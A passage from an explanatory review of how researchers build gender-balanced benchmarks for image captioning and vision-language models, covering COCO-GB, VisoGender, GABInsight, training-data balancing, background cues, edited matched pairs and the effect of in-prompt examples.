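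A random sample with equal numbers of women and men still has most of the surfboards in the men's pictures. Tang and colleagues dealt with this in 2021 by building COCO-GB V1, whose 500 images of each gender also have similar objects. The average men's share across object types is 52%, down from 65%. They report that the average error of existing captioning models rose from 7.7% on the original test images to 12.1% on the new ones. (The 11 results they publish average 8.5% and 12.3%.)

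On the new images, the models' error rates were 16.7% for women and 7.7% for men. If women were about a quarter of the original test, these rates would average 10% with the original mix of women and men. So roughly half of the rise in errors comes from weighting women more heavily, and the rest probably comes from pictures with less helpful context.

The new test also changed the ranking of the models. On the original images, AdapAtt had the second-lowest error of the 11 models, at 5.5%, while LRCN had 11.3%. On COCO-GB V1, AdapAtt's error was 15.3%, above LRCN's 14.0%. AdapAtt misgendered 26.8% of the women, the highest rate of any model, but only 3.8% of the men.

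Training that raised the usual caption scores sometimes also increased errors. Tang and colleagues compared ordinary versions of three models with versions trained to maximise CIDEr, and found that error rates for women were 5.1 points higher on average in the CIDEr-trained versions.

COCO-GB V2 is a harder test that requires retraining the models. Tang and colleagues moved unusual combinations of gender and object, such as women with skateboards, into the test set, but left enough pictures of each object for training. All the standard models they tried had worse gender results on V2 than on V1.

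### Choosing or generating images to fill every cell

Hall, Abrantes and colleagues (2023) built the *VISOGENDER* test with equal counts of women and men from the start. Its 690 images cover 23 occupations. For each occupation, five pictures show a woman alone and five show a man alone. Another 20 show the worker with a second person, such as a doctor with a patient, with five for each combination of genders. The model has to choose between "his" and "her" in a phrase such as "the doctor and her patient".

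| Model | Accuracy, one person | Gap, men minus women | Accuracy, two people of different genders | Gap, men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 92% | −14 points | 36% | −35 points |
| BLIP-2 | 92% | −9 points | 60% | +9 points |
| GIT | 96% | −7 points | 48% | −47 points |

When an image shows two people of different genders, a model that can't tell which one is the doctor may choose the wrong pronoun even if it recognises both genders. CLIP's 36% is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. Equal counts make it easy to interpret the direction of the accuracy gap between women and men, and all three models were more accurate for women when the worker was alone.

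A search test on the same collection favoured men instead. For a neutral phrase such as "the doctor and their patient", men made up about 58% of CLIP's top ten results. Chance would not easily explain that excess across 23 occupations, but the smaller excess in the top five could be chance. A model can therefore favour women on one task and men on another, even when both tasks use equal numbers of women and men.

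Five images of each gender are too few to judge a single occupation. If a model gets all five pictures of women right and four of the five pictures of men, one picture accounts for the entire 20-point gap. Combining the occupations gives 115 single-person images of each gender, which is enough to show that CLIP's 14-point gap is probably real.

Selection also affects which occupations the test covers. Hall and colleagues dropped those without enough suitable pictures, and they warn that the missing ones are not random. They couldn't find five usable pictures of a woman plumber with a male client, for example. Occupations with the most lopsided pictures are probably more likely to be missing, even though web images provide the fewest counterexamples for them when a model is trained.

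Image generators can supply combinations of gender and activity that image searches can't. For *GABInsight*, Abdollahi, Ghaznavi and colleagues (2024) used DALL-E 3 to make about 5,500 pictures of people doing activities associated with one gender. For each activity, at least 26 pictures show a person of the expected gender acting alone, and at least 26 show a person of the unexpected gender acting alone. At least 26 more of each kind add a bystander of the other gender.

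The team asked 12 models to choose between captions with the genders swapped. With one person in the picture, average accuracy was about 80% whether or not that person had the expected gender. With two people, accuracy was about 13 points lower when the person doing the activity had the unexpected gender. For example, a model might pick the correct caption for a woman repairing a device alone, but pick the caption that says a man is repairing it when a man is standing nearby.

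A balanced test of single-person pictures would have missed this. The results may not carry over exactly to photographs, because DALL-E 3 could have drawn women and men differently in ways that affect the score.

### Equal counts in the training data

Balancing the test set reveals errors but doesn't reduce them. In 2018, Burns and colleagues tried to reduce them by repeating training images of women until they equaled the number of images of men. The share of women misgendered fell only from 34.1% to 33.8%. Tang and colleagues further trained another captioning model on 4,000 images of each gender. Its error rate fell from 25.1% to 24.3% for women and rose from 4.4% to 7.4% for men.

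Both teams suggest that the link between gender and context survived. The arithmetic supports them. Repeating every picture of a woman 2.4 times, on average, multiplies the ratio of women to men by 2.4 for every object:

new ratio of women to men = 2.4 × old ratio

Equalising the total numbers of images of women and men in COCO would raise women's share of surfboard images from about 10% to 21%, and of oven images from 44% to 65%. A surfboard would still be a cue that the person is a man, and an oven would become a cue that the person is a woman. Equalising the counts for each object would help, but images also contain combinations of objects, rooms and poses, and both teams consider it impractical to balance them all.

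Changing how the model learns worked better. Burns and colleagues' Equalizer model trains on images and on copies of them with the person covered up. Training penalizes the model if "man" and "woman" are not equally likely on the covered copies, and also if it isn't confident in the right word when the person is visible. The share of women misgendered fell to 13.0%, while the share of men misgendered rose slightly, from 4.2% to 4.6%.

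Equalizer also wrote neutral words such as "person" more often, so it named men's gender correctly in 59% of captions, down from 75%. For women, the figure rose from 46% to 57%. Training it required an outline of every person. When the researchers covered the people in the test images, it still wrote about two captions with male words for each one with female words.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2024) found results more favourable to balancing. It weakened the links between gender and occupation, and it also reduced CLIP's general bias towards "man" or "woman". The team measured this bias as the average difference between the probabilities of the two words across 8,000 random images from ImageNet, a standard collection that mostly isn't about people. Training on more data from the original source made little difference.

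Balanced data had a strong effect on this preference even when it made up only the last 10% of training, so a developer may not need to retrain a model from the beginning. By the same reasoning, later training on lopsided data could bring the preference back.

The older captioning results don't contradict this, because the studies balanced and measured different things. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues equalised gender overall and also removed its correlation with occupation. They measured a model's default towards "man" across mostly unrelated pictures, whereas the captioning studies counted mistakes about people. A model without that default may still guess a person's gender from objects such as a surfboard.

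### Clues that survive balancing

*Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018) argues that equal counts don't solve the problem. Meister, Zhao and colleagues build on this and other work in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2023), which asks which parts of an image reveal gender. They removed most of the information from COCO images, trained classifiers on what was left, and measured how well each one could still separate women from men.

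The measure, AUC, is the probability that a classifier ranks a random image of one gender and a random image of the other in the right order. Random guessing gives 50%.

| What the classifier received | AUC on COCO |
|---|---|
| The whole image | 93.4% |
| A list of the objects present | 75.4% |
| The person's silhouette, without the background | 74.8% |
| The background, with a rectangle covering the person | 70.8% |
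| The person's pose, rescaled and centred | 58.0% |
| The size and position of the person's rectangle | 58.0% |
| The image's average red, green and blue | 58.0% |

Three numbers describing an image's average colour are enough to predict the person's labelled gender better than guessing. Meister and colleagues suggest that this is because many pictures of men show grassy sports fields, while many pictures of women are close-ups. People labelled female also fill more of the image on average (18%, compared with 13% for people labelled male), and their poses tend to be more static.

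Covering the person with a rectangle still leaves clues in the rectangle's size and position. But the rectangle alone gives only 58%, so the background adds a good deal. Classifiers trained on COCO also did better than chance on OpenImages, so the clues aren't just a quirk of how COCO was collected.

Meister and colleagues repeated the tests on balanced data and got similar results. One would expect this from AUC, because randomly removing pictures of men changes how many there are but not the proportion that show sports fields.

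Trying to erase clues to gender can damage the pictures. Meister and colleagues examined an adversarial method from *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* that trains one network to hide gender from another. Of the pixels it removed, 77% were in the background, including parts that a model might need to recognise objects. Meister and colleagues recommend keeping the clues and reporting results separately for women and men, and for different scenes where the scene matters.

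They do not claim that every clue causes harm, or that a model trained for another task will use it. A classifier trained to find gender in average colour shows that the information is there, but finding out whether a captioning model relies on it requires changing the colour and checking whether the caption changes.

### Matched pairs

Smith and colleagues tried to separate the person from the background. They took COCO images of one person, cut out the rectangle around that person and gave it to an image editor with instructions such as "turn this person into a woman". They pasted the result back to produce versions of the same scene, one with a woman and one with a man.

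Many edits failed, so the team used CLIP's representation of images to find each edit's nearest neighbours among real and edited pictures. They kept an edit only if enough neighbours were real photographs and enough had the intended gender. Of 11,541 original images, 3,973 yielded a usable pair. CLIP recognised the intended gender in 95.5% of the final edits, up from 83.9% before filtering.

Their reason for making the pairs came from a test of search results. A neutral caption serves as the query, and the test compares each gender's share of the top results with its share of the whole collection:

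skew = ln(share of the results ÷ share of the collection)

The score for a query, MaxSkew, is the larger of the two genders' values. On balanced COCO images, CLIP averaged 0.24 for the top 25 results. A simple program that matched captions by their words, after all gender words were removed, scored 0.25, roughly the score of a result list with 64% of one gender. Random selection scored 0.14, because 25 results rarely split evenly.

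The program could not have been biased by gender, yet it appeared as biased as CLIP. Captions about skateboarding match pictures of skateboarders, who are mostly men, and equalising the total numbers of men and women in the dataset doesn't change that.

The edited pairs reduced the differences between models:

| Model | MaxSkew, balanced photographs | MaxSkew, edited pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.26 | 0.23 |
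| CLIP-clip | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| DebiasCLIP | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| OpenCLIP, trained on LAION-400M | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| OpenCLIP, trained on two billion LAION pairs | 0.27 | 0.23 |

CLIP-clip, which drops the parts of CLIP's representation most closely tied to gender, looks clearly better than CLIP on photographs but almost the same on the pairs. Much of its apparent advantage may therefore come from how it handles backgrounds.

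Smith and colleagues go further and attribute much of the measured bias to background. The scores support this less strongly, because CLIP's fell only from 0.26 to 0.23. A program unaffected by gender would tend to rank both versions of a picture together, giving a split of about 13 to 12 and a score near 0.04. Most of the remaining 0.23 must therefore come from differences between the edited people.

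Those differences may include more than gender. The team warns that the editor could add pink clothes to women or beards to men, and that the filter favours simple scenes. Matched pairs control the background well, but they measure how a model responds to the way the editor depicts women and men.

Hirota found in 2025 that background and similar features can strongly influence bias scores, which suggests that this remains a problem for current benchmarks. A developer who sees a gap on a balanced test still has to check whether it persists when the setting stays the same.

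### Natural examples and equal tests

In their 2026 study, Xiang and colleagues draw the example pictures in their prompts from pools with natural counts of women and men, but test models on equal or nearly equal numbers of each.

| Source and task | Pool of examples, women and men | Test images, women and men |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, captions | 267 and 538 | 1,065 and 1,065 |
| Densely Captioned Images, captions | 30 and 45 | 119 and 119 |
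| VisualCoT, questions about images | 264 and 804 | 1,056 and 1,056 |

This design lets the team vary the examples while keeping the test fixed. The results below are for Phi-3.5-vision writing COCO captions. A negative gap means more errors on women.

| Eight examples in the prompt | Men's error rate minus women's, in points |
|---|---|
| None | −0.09 |
| Random choice from the pool | −1.01 |
| Men only | −1.88 |
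| Four women and four men | −0.75 |
| Women only | +2.14 |
| Pictures most similar to the test image | −2.25 |
| Captions most similar to the test image | −2.35 |

Choosing the most similar pictures as examples, a common way to improve a model's answers, produced a gap at least as large as using only men. The pool has twice as many men as women, and the method doesn't control gender. Equalising the pool only partly reduced the problem, because the eight most similar pictures can still be mostly of one gender. Using equal numbers of men and women in the examples themselves gave a smaller gap, but the difference from choosing examples at random is too small to mean much.

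Xiang and colleagues conclude that the gender of the people in the examples given to a model matters when the answer itself contains gendered language. After eight examples of men, Qwen-VL chose the wrong pronoun for 85.5% of the women workers in VisoGender's two-person pictures, compared with 9.7% after eight examples of women. When three of the models answered questions about images, the gender of the people in the examples made almost no difference.

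The smaller test set shows why equal counts also need to be large. Xiang and colleagues report that, without examples, three of the six models favour one gender on COCO and the other on Densely Captioned Images. But on Densely Captioned Images, each of those three gaps is 0.84 points, or one image out of 119. For MiniCPM-o 2.6, the COCO gap is also a single image, out of 1,065. Its reversal therefore depends on one image in each set and is not reliable evidence about the model.

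### Does forcing balance misrepresent the world?

Qiu and colleagues defend the unequal counts in PAO-EvalBias by arguing that forced balance could misrepresent reality and introduce biases of its own. They add that the dataset is meant to test models rather than to impose a gender distribution.

The argument is strong for a collection that claims to describe the world. Adding women until they make up half of the mechanics would ruin any estimate of how often mechanics are women. The argument is much weaker for a test, whose purpose is to find out how a model performs on women and on men. Accuracy on women mechanics is meaningful even if they are 2% of the workforce, and measuring it requires enough pictures of them. Qiu and colleagues concede part of this, agreeing that similar counts would make comparisons of accuracy more robust.

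PAO-EvalBias is also an awkward example of natural counts, because most of its cells reflect a search target.

A test with large cells doesn't prevent anyone from taking the real mix into account. If *s* is women's share wherever the model will be used, then:

overall error = s × error on women + (1 − s) × error on men

The 2018 captioning model misgendered 34.1% of women and 4.2% of men. Its overall error would be 19% with equal numbers of women and men, 13% at COCO's mix, and 5% if women were 2% of the people. The 5% figure could accurately predict overall error in a place where nearly everyone is a man, but the model would still misgender a third of the women there, and readers couldn't work out that rate from the overall figure alone.

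Qiu and colleagues' concern does apply to the pictures inside each cell. If the extra women mechanics are models posing in clean overalls, the test may be a poor guide to how a model handles photographs from real garages. Matching the backgrounds, as in COCO-GB and the edited pairs, also makes a test less like ordinary use, because real pictures of women and men differ in setting. Such tests are more useful for finding out why a model fails than for predicting how often it will fail.

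For the mechanics in PAO-EvalBias, a good test would keep all 620 pictures of men and add a few hundred of women working in ordinary garages. It would report accuracy for each gender with an uncertainty interval. A smaller set of matched pairs could then show how much of any gap depends on the person rather than the garage.
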